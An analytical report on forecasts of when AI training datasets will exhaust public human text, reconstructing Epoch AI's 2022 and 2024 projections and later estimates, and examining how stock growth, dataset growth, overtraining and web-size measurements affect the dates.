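Slowing stock growth can't be the main reason. Even if the low-quality stock did not grow at all, the formula would give 2034.0, still later than the published date. An earlier starting date can't be the whole explanation, because it would move both results by the same number of years.

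Combining an earlier start with faster dataset growth reproduces the published dates exactly. If datasets held 2 trillion words at the beginning of 2022 and doubled every 13 months, the formula gives 2032.4 for low-quality text and 2024.5 for high-quality text. That doubling time is within the team's range of 11.2 to 20.9 months. The same inputs give dates within about a year of the high end of the low-quality interval and within a few months of the other three interval limits. This is only a reconstruction, and the team ran its calculation over ranges of values, which can also move a median. But if the reconstruction is right, the difference comes from the assumptions about datasets and has little to do with the growth of the stock.

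### What became of the 2024 date

In April 2024, as Quach reported, Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report* repeated Epoch AI's prediction that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI was already preparing to withdraw the prediction, and Sevilla said there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now". Two months later, Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to 2028.

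Epoch AI had changed its estimate of how much text was usable. In 2022 it had counted about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated material such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger, this raised the estimate fivefold. Epoch also began to allow for training on the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. In explaining the new date, Epoch did not mention growth in the stock of text.

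At the 2022 paper's growth rates, a fivefold increase in the stock of high-quality text delays exhaustion by 3.3 years, and allowing for repetition adds another 1.4 to 3.3 years. The published date moved by less than this total, partly because the team also raised its estimate of dataset growth. High-quality text would have had to grow by about 35 percent a year, instead of 4.5 percent, for its growth alone to delay exhaustion by three and a half years.

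Datasets reached the estimated limit at about the predicted time. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. This exceeded the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text but was within its range. Developers could keep expanding their datasets because much of the web text that the team had left out of the estimate turned out to be good enough to train on.

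## Epoch AI's 2024 projection

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues replaced their separate dates for high-quality and low-quality text with a single projection for the effective stock. Their median exhaustion date was 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Their range for stock growth runs from 0 to 10 percent a year, and the exhaustion dates at the two ends are less than six months apart.

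### The stock and the two dataset trends

The model takes the amount of text on the indexed web and lets it grow at a steady rate:

S(y) = S₀ × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

Here y is the year, y₀ is the starting year and S₀ is the stock in that year. The adjustments for quality and repetition multiply the stock by factors that don't depend on the year, so the effective stock also grows at the rate g. The range for g starts at zero partly because Google's index had shown no lasting growth over the previous decade, even though the number of internet users kept rising.

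On the other side of the comparison, the team projected dataset sizes in two ways. One continues the historical trend:

D_H(y) = D₀ × 10^(0.38 × (y − y₀))

The growth rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year has an interval from 0.27 to 0.48, which corresponds to datasets that grow between 1.9-fold and 3-fold a year. The other projection applies the compute-optimal rule to C(y), the computation that the largest training run is expected to use in year y:

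D_C(y) = √(20 × C(y) / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues also used this rule to estimate dataset sizes that developers had kept secret. They estimated that training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations each. If the developers followed the compute-optimal ratio, each model would have used about 13 trillion tokens. That is close to the largest datasets with published sizes at the time, 12 trillion tokens for DBRX and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

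The historical trend is hard to square with the expected growth of computation. For compute-optimal datasets to grow 2.4-fold a year, computation must grow by the square of that, or about 5.8-fold. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, the director of Epoch AI expected computation to grow about fourfold a year until the end of the decade, which would only double datasets each year. The 2024 paper acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. The team kept both trends and gave them equal weight:

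F_D(y) = ½ × (F_H(y) + F_C(y))

Each F is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the largest dataset in year y is no bigger than a given size. The mixture therefore averages probabilities instead of dataset sizes. If the historical trend gives a 90 percent chance that datasets have caught up with the stock by a certain year, and the computation-based trend gives 50 percent, the mixture gives 70 percent.

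This way of combining the trends makes the late end of the published interval depend mainly on the computation-based trend. If the 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent probability on each side, the chance of exhaustion by 2032 is 90 percent. The computation-based trend must then give at least an 80 percent chance by that year, even if the historical trend gives 100 percent.

### Reproducing the 2028 median

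The two-curve formula gives the same median. With the standard example's inputs and stock growth of 5 percent a year, it gives a wait of 4.12 years from the start of 2024, which puts exhaustion at 2028.1, or early 2028. The match is close partly because of the starting size chosen. If datasets start at 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, the date becomes 2027.6. Switching between these two reasonable starting sizes moves the date about as much as varying g across its whole range.

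Epoch AI estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens in 2024, but expected datasets to reach about 400 trillion tokens at the exhaustion date. The difference reflects growth in the stock. At 5 percent a year, 300 trillion tokens would grow to 367 trillion by early 2028, which rounds to 400 trillion.

Sevilla worked out the corresponding amount of computation in the AXRP interview. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Multiplying tokens by parameters and then by 6 gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, which matches the paper's figure of about 5 × 10²⁸. Compute-optimal computation rises with the square of dataset size, so four years of 5 percent growth in the stock raise the computation it can support by about half. The same growth delays exhaustion by less than three months.

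A training run of that size would have been far out of reach in 2024. Sevilla estimated that a year's production of H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, could support a run of about 10²⁸ operations, a fifth as much. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether it was a coincidence that developers would have enough computation to train on the whole web just as datasets were projected to reach that size. Sevilla thought it was, because the amount of text depends on how many people use the internet, not on chips. But the 2028 date still requires developers to obtain the chips by then.

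### The footnote on stock growth

Villalobos and colleagues remark in a footnote that even 20 percent growth a year would matter little. They equate ten years of growth at that rate, instead of 10 percent, with one extra year of dataset growth. The arithmetic is correct. Over ten years, the stock grows by a factor of 6.19 at 20 percent and 2.59 at 10 percent. The ratio is 2.39, or 0.378 orders of magnitude, almost exactly the 0.38 that datasets gain in a year.

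One year is only a rough estimate of the delay, though, because a stock that grows by 20 percent a year keeps growing while datasets catch up. If exhaustion were ten years away at 10 percent growth, raising the rate to 20 percent would delay it by about 15 months. The projected wait is a little over four years, so the delay is less than seven months. The footnote therefore overstates the delay for the median projection, which makes the team's conclusion more secure.

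AI output doesn't count as part of the stock, but it shows how a large new source of text would affect the exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or 15 percent of the effective stock. If every token were as useful as human writing, adding that amount each year to a stock that otherwise grows by 5 percent a year would delay exhaustion by about six months. Ten times as much output would delay it by 2.6 years. The delay depends heavily on the volume of output and on whether models can learn from such text at all.

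### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others at the values used above.

| Input | Range | Exhaustion date | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stock | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens | 2026.8 to 2029.6 | 2.8 |
| Dataset growth | 0.48 to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year | 2027.2 to 2029.9 | 2.7 |
| Overtraining | fivefold to none | 2027.1 to 2028.1 | 1.0 |
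| Stock growth, g | 0 to 10 percent a year | 2027.9 to 2028.4 | 0.5 |

The size of the stock and the growth of datasets each affect the projected exhaustion date more than five times as much as the growth of the stock does. These effects are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published its intervals at different confidence levels: 95 percent for the raw amounts of text, 90 percent for the effective stock and 80 percent for the exhaustion date.

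Converting the ranges to the same confidence level doesn't change the ranking much. If the uncertainty in the effective stock follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 80 percent interval moves the date by 2.2 years instead of 2.8. If the interval for dataset growth is a 95 percent interval, narrowing it to 80 percent leaves a difference of about 1.7 years. Both differences are more than three times the effect of g's full range.

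Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, keeps the same range for the stock but revises the growth of training datasets to 2.7-fold a year. Using that factor from 2024 onwards brings exhaustion forward by six months, as much as lowering g from 10 percent to zero does.

The published 80 percent interval extends to 2032, later than the inputs in the table can explain. If the uncertainties in the stock and in dataset growth are independent, combining them gives an 80 percent interval from late 2026 to the second half of 2029. The extra years probably come from the half of the mixture in which computation slows down.

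### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes that developers train their models compute-optimally. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that fivefold overtraining would bring exhaustion forward to 2027, and 100-fold overtraining to 2025. The formula gives 2027.1 and 2025.3.

Overtraining also lowers the amount of computation at which text runs out. The team put it at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations for fivefold overtraining, roughly an eighth of the compute-optimal figure. A model with a fifth as many parameters takes a fifth as much computation to train on the same dataset. The rest of the reduction occurs because text runs out a year earlier, when the stock is somewhat smaller.

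To decide how much overtraining to expect, the team built a simple model of a developer's profits. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the dataset size D and the price P of each token that users pay for. Profit, measured in units of computation, is:

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens that users buy. Generating each one takes about 2N operations, and training the model takes 6ND. A fixed computing budget has to cover both.

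The answer depends on how users respond to quality and price. In the model, demand is proportional to L^(−r) × P^(−h), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove and P is the price. A higher r means demand rises more steeply as quality improves, and a higher h means it falls more steeply as the price rises. The team considered values of r of about 7 or more, because at lower values extra spending on training would not increase profits. It kept h above 1 so that a price increase reduces the total amount users spend.

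With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. Raising h to 2 makes about fivefold overtraining the most profitable choice. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the most profitable degree of overtraining rises with the computing budget and reaches about 100-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Customers' sensitivity to prices could therefore shift the exhaustion date by more than the growth of the web does, and there is little evidence on the right values of r and h.

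The profit model leaves out the cost of gathering text. This is reasonable while text is plentiful, but a developer who is running short has less reason to overtrain. The team estimated that such a developer could keep making progress for another three to six years, though more and more slowly, by enlarging only the model.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The later date came from the two changes described above, counting filtered web text as usable and counting repeated epochs. Villalobos and colleagues based the first on 2023 work by Guilherme Penedo and colleagues, and the second on 2023 work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. Together the changes raise the old estimate of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, which is below the new central estimate of 300 trillion but within its interval.

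The size of the revision follows almost directly from these numbers. The new estimate is 30 times larger than the old one, and datasets take about four years to grow 30-fold. Growth in the stock after 2024 contributes less than three months of those four years.

### What happens if computation slows

The conclusion that stock growth hardly matters depends on datasets continuing to grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which they don't do in the computation-based half of the model. That half follows a 2022 projection in which Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for the computation used in the largest training runs. On each path, the doubling time gradually lengthens from six months towards 20. The researchers gave a weight of 75 percent to a scenario in which the fast pace could last about eight more years, 20 percent to one in which it could last 12, and 5 percent to one in which it could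 last 18.

On the median path, computation grows 3.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2030 and 2.4-fold a year in the 2030s. Compute-optimal datasets therefore grow 1.9-fold a year in the first period and 1.5-fold a year in the second. In 2030, the bottom of the 95 percent interval for computation is about 90 times lower than the median, while the top is only about six times higher.

The table below compares these paths with steady dataset growth. It starts with an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2024. Values for the years between published figures are estimates based on constant growth from one figure to the next.

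| Path of dataset growth | g = 0% | g = 5% | g = 10% | g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 0.38 orders of magnitude a year | 2027.9 | 2028.1 | 2028.4 | 2028.9 |
| Median computation | 2029.6 | 2030.0 | 2030.9 | 2033.3 |
| Bottom of the 95% interval for computation | 2036.7 | 2039.2 | 2042.9 | 2057.8 |

With median computation, raising the growth rate of web text (g) from 0 to 10 percent delays exhaustion by 1.3 years. Raising it to 20 percent adds another 2.4 years and moves the date to 2033, which is outside the published interval. With computation at the bottom of its interval, the same two increases add about six years and then about 15 more. The team's remark that growth of 20 percent would make little difference is therefore true for the historical trend but not for the computation-based trend, which has half the weight in its model.

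These results are somewhat uncertain because Villalobos and colleagues modelled computation "following" the 2022 projection in their 2024 paper, and may have updated it. They described the computation-based trend as closely matching the historical one until around 2030. But the median path above gives compute-optimal datasets of about 395 trillion tokens in that year, while steady growth from 10 trillion in 2024 gives 1,900 trillion. If they used a faster path, the delays before 2030 would be shorter than in the table. However, their computation-based projections put exhaustion between 2025 and 2030, depending on how much developers overtrain, and the latest of these dates agrees with the median path at 5 percent growth.

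The very late dates also exaggerate the effect of the stock, because few people expect the web to keep growing by 10 or 20 percent a year for decades. In the team's more realistic model, which is based on internet use, the stock grows by about 8 percent a year in 2024 and more slowly every year after that. At the bottom of the computation interval, this growth delays exhaustion by about three years compared with a constant stock, half the delay from steady 10 percent growth. The slowdown in computation has a larger effect, moving the date by seven years even if the stock stays constant.

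The slowdown changes the footnote's comparison in the same way. Compute-optimal datasets then grow by only 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, so the extra 0.38 orders of magnitude in the stock would equal more than four years of dataset growth instead of one.

Sevilla described a more extreme possibility to AXRP, in which AI stagnates and economic growth, about 3 percent a year, limits the growth of computation. If computation grew at that rate, compute-optimal datasets would grow by only 1.5 percent a year, and a stock growing by 2 percent would stay ahead of them indefinitely. Better chips would probably make computation grow faster, but at such low rates small differences in g would determine whether datasets ever catch up with the stock.

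## Other published projections and the growth they assume

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that AI training would exhaust the stock of text in 2028. Two months later, Epoch AI published a broader report on how far AI training could scale by 2030, which put the limit on text about five years away, in 2029. The June paper started from an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and datasets of 10 trillion, a factor of 30. The August report started from 500 trillion and 15 trillion, which Epoch AI rounded to the same factor.

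The later date comes from slower dataset growth. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fourfold a year, in which case compute-optimal datasets would double each year instead of growing 2.4-fold. That change alone lengthens the time to exhaustion from 3.9 years to 4.9.

### The half year that Epoch AI left out

The five-year figure assumes a constant stock. In a footnote, Epoch AI wrote that it expected public text to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would add 50 percent by 2030. It included this growth in its final estimates for 2030 but left it out of the discussion because of its "small significance". Epoch AI attributes the rate to its earlier work, where the closest match is the 7.15 percent in the 2022 paper. The June 2024 paper has only a range of 0 to 10 percent.

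Growth of 7 percent lengthens the time until exhaustion from 4.9 years to 5.4 and moves the date from mid-2029 to early 2030. With the unrounded gap of 33, the times are 5.1 and 5.6 years. The delay is about half a year in both cases, so Epoch AI was right that growth has little effect on the date.

The effect on the largest possible training run is bigger. A compute-optimal model trained on 500 trillion tokens would have 25 trillion parameters and take 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations, well under half of the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI thought developers could reach by 2030. If the stock grows to 750 trillion tokens, the limit rises to 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations, not far short of the projected run. But if training computation grows fourfold a year, developers go from the first limit to the second in about seven months.

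Epoch AI's summary puts the indexed web at 500 trillion words, but the body of the report puts it at 500 trillion tokens. Tokens must be the intended unit, because the June estimate was 510 trillion tokens. Anyone who took the summary literally would start with 625 trillion tokens and project exhaustion four months later, an error nearly as large as the one caused by omitting growth.

Epoch AI estimates the stock of training data at 100 trillion tokens if only existing collections count, and 3,000 trillion if private data is included. If training datasets double in size every year and the stock doesn't grow, they would exhaust it in 2.7 years on the low estimate and 7.6 years on the high one.

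The report also illustrates how developers could have the equivalent of 20 quadrillion tokens of data by 2030. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and assumes the total doubles by 2030, which requires growth of 12 percent a year. Developers then discard 80 percent and train on the rest for ten epochs. Since datasets double every year, the doubling of the stock allows one more year of dataset growth. The ten epochs allow another 3.3 years if every pass is as useful as new text.

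### Dates that come from the 2024 paper

A December 2024 feature in Nature gives the best-known short version of the argument. Usable text grows by less than 10 percent a year while training datasets more than double, so the datasets become as large as the stock of usable text around 2028. These results come from Villalobos and colleagues, so the feature doesn't independently support the date.

The article also leaves out the effective stock, on which its 2028 date depends. The only total it gives for internet text is the much larger estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms. It puts current datasets at about 36 trillion words, or 45 trillion tokens. Even if the web added no text, datasets of that size, growing 2.4-fold a year, would not reach 3,100 trillion tokens until late 2029.

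Villalobos also told Nature that training datasets had grown 100-fold since 2020. That is 3.2-fold a year if the growth took four years, or 2.5-fold a year if it took five. Only the five-year figure is close to the rate in the 2024 paper. With a gap of 30 and a constant stock, the slower rate delays exhaustion by more than eight months.

According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the 2026 AI Index Report discusses "peak data" and cites projections that high-quality text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Those years match the 80 percent interval that Villalobos and colleagues published in 2024, so the citation is not evidence that anyone has made a new estimate of how fast the stock of text grows.

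### Where the 3 percent figure comes from

In their September 2025 preprint, Kim and colleagues assume that web data grows 3 percent a year and that pre-training computation grows fourfold a year. They kept both numbers in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They cite Villalobos and colleagues and an Epoch AI study of computation, but do not show how they arrived at the 3 percent.

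Kim and colleagues probably took their figure of 3 percent a year from one of two growth rates in the paper by Villalobos and colleagues. One is for the amount of plain text on an average page in Common Crawl, and the other is for the number of internet users. Both range from 2 to 4 percent, with a midpoint of 3 percent. Neither measures the growth of the stock directly, and Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate that the stock grows by 3 percent a year.

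The stock of web text grows at the same rate as text per page only if the number of pages stays constant. That assumption is defensible because Google's index had shown no lasting growth. The average page held about 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, an increase of 3.8 percent a year. If the number of pages is constant, 3 percent a year is a reasonable low estimate of the stock's growth.

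The number of internet users is a worse guide because it tracks the text added each year rather than the accumulated total. The stock would keep growing even with no new users. The uploads that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for 2024 equal 6 to 16 percent of their central figure for the whole web.

The figure for computation is at the low end of the range in its source. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the 2024 Epoch AI study that Kim and colleagues cite, recommends four- to fivefold growth a year. In 2022, Epoch AI had found fourfold annual growth since 2010. Its trends page, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026), and its list of key findings gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

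The next table converts these rates into dataset growth with the square-root rule and applies a gap of 30.

| Growth of computation | Compute-optimal dataset growth | Wait at 3% stock growth (years) | Wait at 10% stock growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.00 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 5-fold | 2.24 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.45 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

If the stock of text grows 3 percent, raising the assumed growth of computation from fourfold to fivefold brings exhaustion forward by about nine months. Raising the stock's growth from 3 to 10 percent delays exhaustion by five to seven months. The low figure for computation therefore affects the date more than the choice of stock growth does.

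Neither correction weakens Kim and colleagues' case for their research. With their numbers, the computation available per token of web text grows 3.9-fold a year. If computation grows fivefold a year and text grows 10 percent, it grows 4.5-fold.

### Sparse models and a fixed stock of text

Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* treats the amount of natural text as fixed and focuses on demand. Its main argument concerns sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI had noted that such models might use up the stock of text with a tenth of the computation or even less, but left them out because researchers understood their scaling laws poorly. With computation growing fourfold a year, a tenfold reduction in the amount needed would bring exhaustion forward by 1.7 years.

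Nesov used measurements from a January 2025 paper that compared sparse models with ordinary (dense) ones. A sparse model can reach a given quality with less computation, but a compute-optimal one needs more tokens per active parameter than a dense model. It needs about three times as many when one in eight parameters is active, and about six times as many when one in 32 is.

He multiplied these factors by 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Meta found to be best for its largest Llama 3 model, instead of Chinchilla's 20. The ratio becomes 120 for the first kind of sparse model and 240 for the second. With 240 tokens per active parameter, the compute-optimal dataset is:

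D = √(240C/6) = √(40C)

Nesov expected developers to have enough chips in 2026 for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and enough in 2028 or 2029 for one of about 5 × 10²⁸. The amounts of text are in trillions of tokens.

| Training run | 20 tokens per parameter (Chinchilla) | 120 tokens (one in 8 active) | 240 tokens (one in 32 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 115 | 280 | 400 |
| 2028 to 2029 | 410 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

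The 410 trillion tokens in the Chinchilla column match the dataset size at which Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out. A very sparse model trained with the same computation would need about three and a half times as many tokens.

Nesov compared these amounts with the largest datasets developers had disclosed, 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide the equivalent of at most 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest 2026 model would need. The later model would need about 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thought would probably not work well. He therefore estimated that natural text for training would run out around 2029.

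These are the amounts of text needed for compute-optimal training, which can be far more than developers use. A developer who can't find 400 trillion tokens may choose a less sparse model, or train a larger model on less text than is optimal. The calculation shows when the supply of text starts to limit those choices, not how large datasets will be.

One reader objected to the allowance for repetition. The experiments behind it used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and the reader suspected that a dataset of 40 trillion already repeats the same facts many times in different words, so further passes might add less. Someone pointed out in reply that ordinary scaling laws already include diminishing returns from similar text. If only two passes counted at full value instead of five, the equivalent amount of text would fall by 60 percent, and the limit would arrive about a year and a half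 earlier.

Treating the stock of text as fixed makes little difference up to 2028. Nesov estimated that compute was growing 3.55-fold a year, so compute-optimal datasets grow about 1.9-fold a year. If demand is 400 trillion tokens at the start of 2026 and developers can get at most 1,400 trillion from repeated text, demand reaches the limit after 2.0 years if the stock stays constant and 2.3 years if it grows 10 percent a year.

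The assumption is less safe after 2029. Nesov expected the cost of the largest training system to reach $140 billion in 2028 and thought the $770 billion required by 2030 would be unaffordable unless AI became a huge commercial success. If budgets stopped rising, computation would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute-optimal datasets would then grow by 18 percent a year. A stock of text growing by 5 percent a year would match 29 percent of that growth, and one growing by 10 percent would match 57 percent.

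Nesov's claim that there would be no more natural text to work with through 2050 is too strong, because people will keep writing. In the model of internet use from the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, the stock of text would grow 2.6-fold between 2028 and 2050 if the population stayed constant. Nesov expected computation to grow about 2,000-fold over the same period. Compute-optimal datasets would then grow about 45-fold, so the new text would help but fall far short of demand.

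### Epoch AI's 2025 report

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI wrote that training runs could use all public human text before 2030 if current trends continued. The report's data section gives no growth rate for the stock of text. With datasets growing at the report's rate of 2.7-fold a year, the standard example's stock of 300 trillion tokens runs out in 2027.4 if it stays constant and in 2027.8 if it grows by 10 percent a year. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range, would last until early 2029 with 10 percent growth.

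The conclusion is much more sensitive to growth in datasets than to growth in the stock. A constant stock of 300 trillion tokens would last until 2030 if datasets grew less than 1.8-fold a year from 2024. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year, it would last until then if datasets grew less than 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI considered a slowdown in dataset growth possible because developers were putting more computation into reasoning training, which uses problems with checkable answers and needs little human text. It estimated that DeepSeek R1's developers used tens of millions of tokens of human-written data to produce trillions of tokens of AI output for training.

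The report also contains a unit error, in the opposite direction from the one in 2024. Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, but Nature and the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues give the figure as 100 billion words. The 25 percent difference is too small to affect the report's conclusion that AI output could add tens of trillions of tokens a year.

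### The projections compared

The final table includes the historical-trend dates that Epoch AI published in 2022 and the 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues, which is based on the effective stock. Stocks are in trillions of tokens, with words converted at 0.8 words per token. The recomputed dates for the August 2024 report use its rounded gap of 30, and those for *AI in 2030* use a stock of 300 trillion tokens. A cell is blank if the source does not give the figure or gives too little information to recompute the date.

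In the 2022 projection for low-quality text, raising stock growth from 0 to 10 percent delays exhaustion by two and a half years. That projection combines a very large gap with slow dataset growth. In every other row with recomputed dates, the delay is less than ten months.

| Source | Published | Stock | Stock growth per year | Dataset growth per year | Exhaustion date given | Recomputed at 0% | Recomputed at 10% |
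|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low-quality text | October 2022 | 930 | 7.15% | 1.7-fold | 2032.4 | 2034.0 | 2036.5 |
| Epoch AI, high-quality text | October 2022 | 11 | 4 to 5% | 1.7-fold | 2024.5 | 2025.7 | 2026.3 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | June 2024 | 300 | 0 to 10% | 2.4-fold | 2028 | 2027.9 | 2028.4 |
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | August 2024 | 500 | 7% | 2-fold | about 2029 | 2029.5 | 2030.3 |
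| Nature | December 2024 | 3,100 | under 10% | more than 2-fold | around 2028 | | |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | 1,400 (14 passes over 100) | | 1.9-fold | around 2029 | 2028.0 | 2028.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | September 2025 | | 3% | | | | |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | September 2025 | 100 to 1,000 | | 2.7-fold | before 2030 | 2027.4 | 2027.8 |
| Data Stewards, on the AI Index | 2026 | | | | 2026 to 2032 | | |

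## Measurements of how fast web text grows

The stock of web text would have to grow by about 20 percent a year to delay exhaustion by one year. One recent measurement is close to that rate, but the webs it covers hold less than 0.02 percent as much text as Common Crawl's archive. Most other evidence suggests growth of less than 10 percent a year. Much of this evidence is indirect because nobody can count all public text.

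The next table lists the growth rates in the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, and one calculated from their estimate of uploads. The last column applies each rate to the standard example, in which the stock is 30 times the largest dataset and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

| Indicator | Yearly growth | Delay at that rate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Google's index | about 0% | 0 |
| Internet users | 1.8 to 4% | 1 to 2 |
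| Plain text on an average page in Common Crawl | 2 to 4% | 1 to 2 |
| Wikipedia pages | 2.6% | 1 |
| Text uploaded in 2024, as a share of the whole web's stock | 6 to 16% | 3 to 10 |
| Global internet traffic in 2016 | 24% | 15 |

### What the indicators measure

Text per page doesn't measure growth in the number of pages. Pages have kept getting longer since the 2024 paper, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text from Common Crawl's crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. The share with at least 300 words rose from 49 to 54 percent. This shift alone can't have raised the average length by more than about 1.3 percent a year, though the longest pages may also have grown.

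The number of internet users tracks how much text is added each year, not the total stock. The 2024 paper gives the growth in users as 2 to 4 percent in one place and 1.8 percent in another. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, over 240 million more than the year before (TV Technology, *ITU: 6 Billion Now Online Globally*, 2025). That is growth of about 4 percent, at the top of the paper's 2 to 4 percent range.

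Wikipedia's page count comes closest to a direct measurement of a stock, because it includes new pages and leaves out deleted ones. But it covers only one site and misses text that editors add to existing pages.

Internet traffic is the only indicator above 20 percent, but it is the least relevant because most traffic comes from people reading and watching things that already exist. A video with a million viewers adds to traffic with every view but may add no text. Villalobos and colleagues used the traffic figure only as an upper limit.

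### The size of Google's index

The word-count method behind the estimate of Google's index comes from van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*. It scales up the engine's page count for a word by using the word's frequency in a sample of web pages:

pages in the index = pages the engine reports × (pages in the sample / sample pages with the word)

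The team estimated the size of a search engine's index from a sample of 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a hand-edited web directory. If half the sampled pages contain the word "are", and the engine reports a million pages with "are", the index holds about two million pages. One word gives a poor estimate, so the team averaged the results for 28 words, from very common ones such as "and" to rare ones such as "reticular".

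The team tested the method on collections of known size. Its size estimate was within 4 percent for English Wikipedia but 126 percent too high for a collection of New York Times articles, so the method works best when the sample resembles the collection.

Van den Bosch and colleagues repeated the estimate almost every day from March 2006 to January 2015. Their estimate of Google's index peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011, fell to 2 billion in November 2014, and was back at 45.7 billion six weeks later. The web can't have changed that fast. Estimates from individual words largely rose and fell together, and 20 of the 24 changes Google announced to its search systems coincided with jumps. The team concluded that they were mostly measuring changes in the search engine.

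The estimates of the index's size swung 25-fold but had no lasting trend. Growth of 10 percent a year would have multiplied the index by 2.3 over the period, which would be hard to see among such large swings. Growth of 20 percent a year would have multiplied it by five, which should have been easier to notice.

Newer data can't settle the matter, because the daily series has had no data since 15 January 2025. Maurice de Kunder's *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* explains that Google has made it very difficult to retrieve its page counts automatically. The final estimate was at least 3.98 billion pages for the whole indexed web, less than a tenth of the 2011 peak for Google alone.

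Villalobos and colleagues were surprised that the index had not grown. One of their three explanations is that links stop working about as fast as people create pages. According to published estimates, 2 to 16 percent of links break each year, although some of the lost pages reappear at new addresses. Another explanation is that Google limits the size of its index for economic or engineering reasons, and drops the least valuable pages to make room for better ones. If so, the index is a poor measure of the size of the web, but developers would probably filter out much of what Google drops from training data anyway.

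The remaining explanation is that both Google and Common Crawl favour Western sites, while most new internet users live elsewhere. In the language data from Visokay and colleagues, pages entirely in English fell from 39 to 36 percent of the usable pages in Common Crawl between 2019 and 2026, and pages with no English rose from 36 to 37 percent. This small shift is weak evidence against the explanation, because an archive that misses non-Western sites would also miss their growth.

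### Gross and net growth

Gross growth counts all the text people add, while net growth also subtracts the text that disappears. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, or 6 to 16 percent of their estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. This is a gross rate because their model adds up each year's uploads without subtracting text that disappears.

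The range is too wide because the team calculated the stock from the uploads, so a low estimate of one goes with a low estimate of the other. Dividing the low estimate of uploads, 180 trillion, by the low estimate of the stock, 1,900 trillion, gives 9.5 percent. Dividing the high estimates, 500 trillion by 5,200 trillion, gives 9.6 percent. The volume of uploads cancels out, so the percentage depends only on the history of internet use and the assumption that each user writes a constant amount. The result therefore follows from the model and can't serve as independent evidence for it.

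The paper's figures for individual platforms have a similar weakness. They imply that text grows by 10 percent a year on Facebook and 9 percent on Twitter. But the totals for existing text come from assuming that each platform's number of users stayed roughly constant for 10 or 12 years, which makes the growth rate about one divided by the number of years.

Reddit is more informative because researchers have counts of what its users posted. On a logarithmic graph, an exponential curve seems to fit its monthly submissions reasonably well, which makes the slowdown described above easy to miss. That slowdown is a reason not to project a young platform's growth rate far into the future.

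Losses can be as large as additions. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, compared the addresses in 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. The longer the time between two crawls, the fewer addresses they had in common. The researchers fitted this pattern with a simple formula:

share of addresses found again after t years = c × αᵗ

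Here c is the share of available pages that each crawl reaches, and α is the share of addresses that survive for a year. The study found that c was 0.46 and α was 0.73, so 27 percent of addresses disappeared each year. In the model, a new address replaces each lost one, so gross growth is 27 percent a year and net growth is zero.

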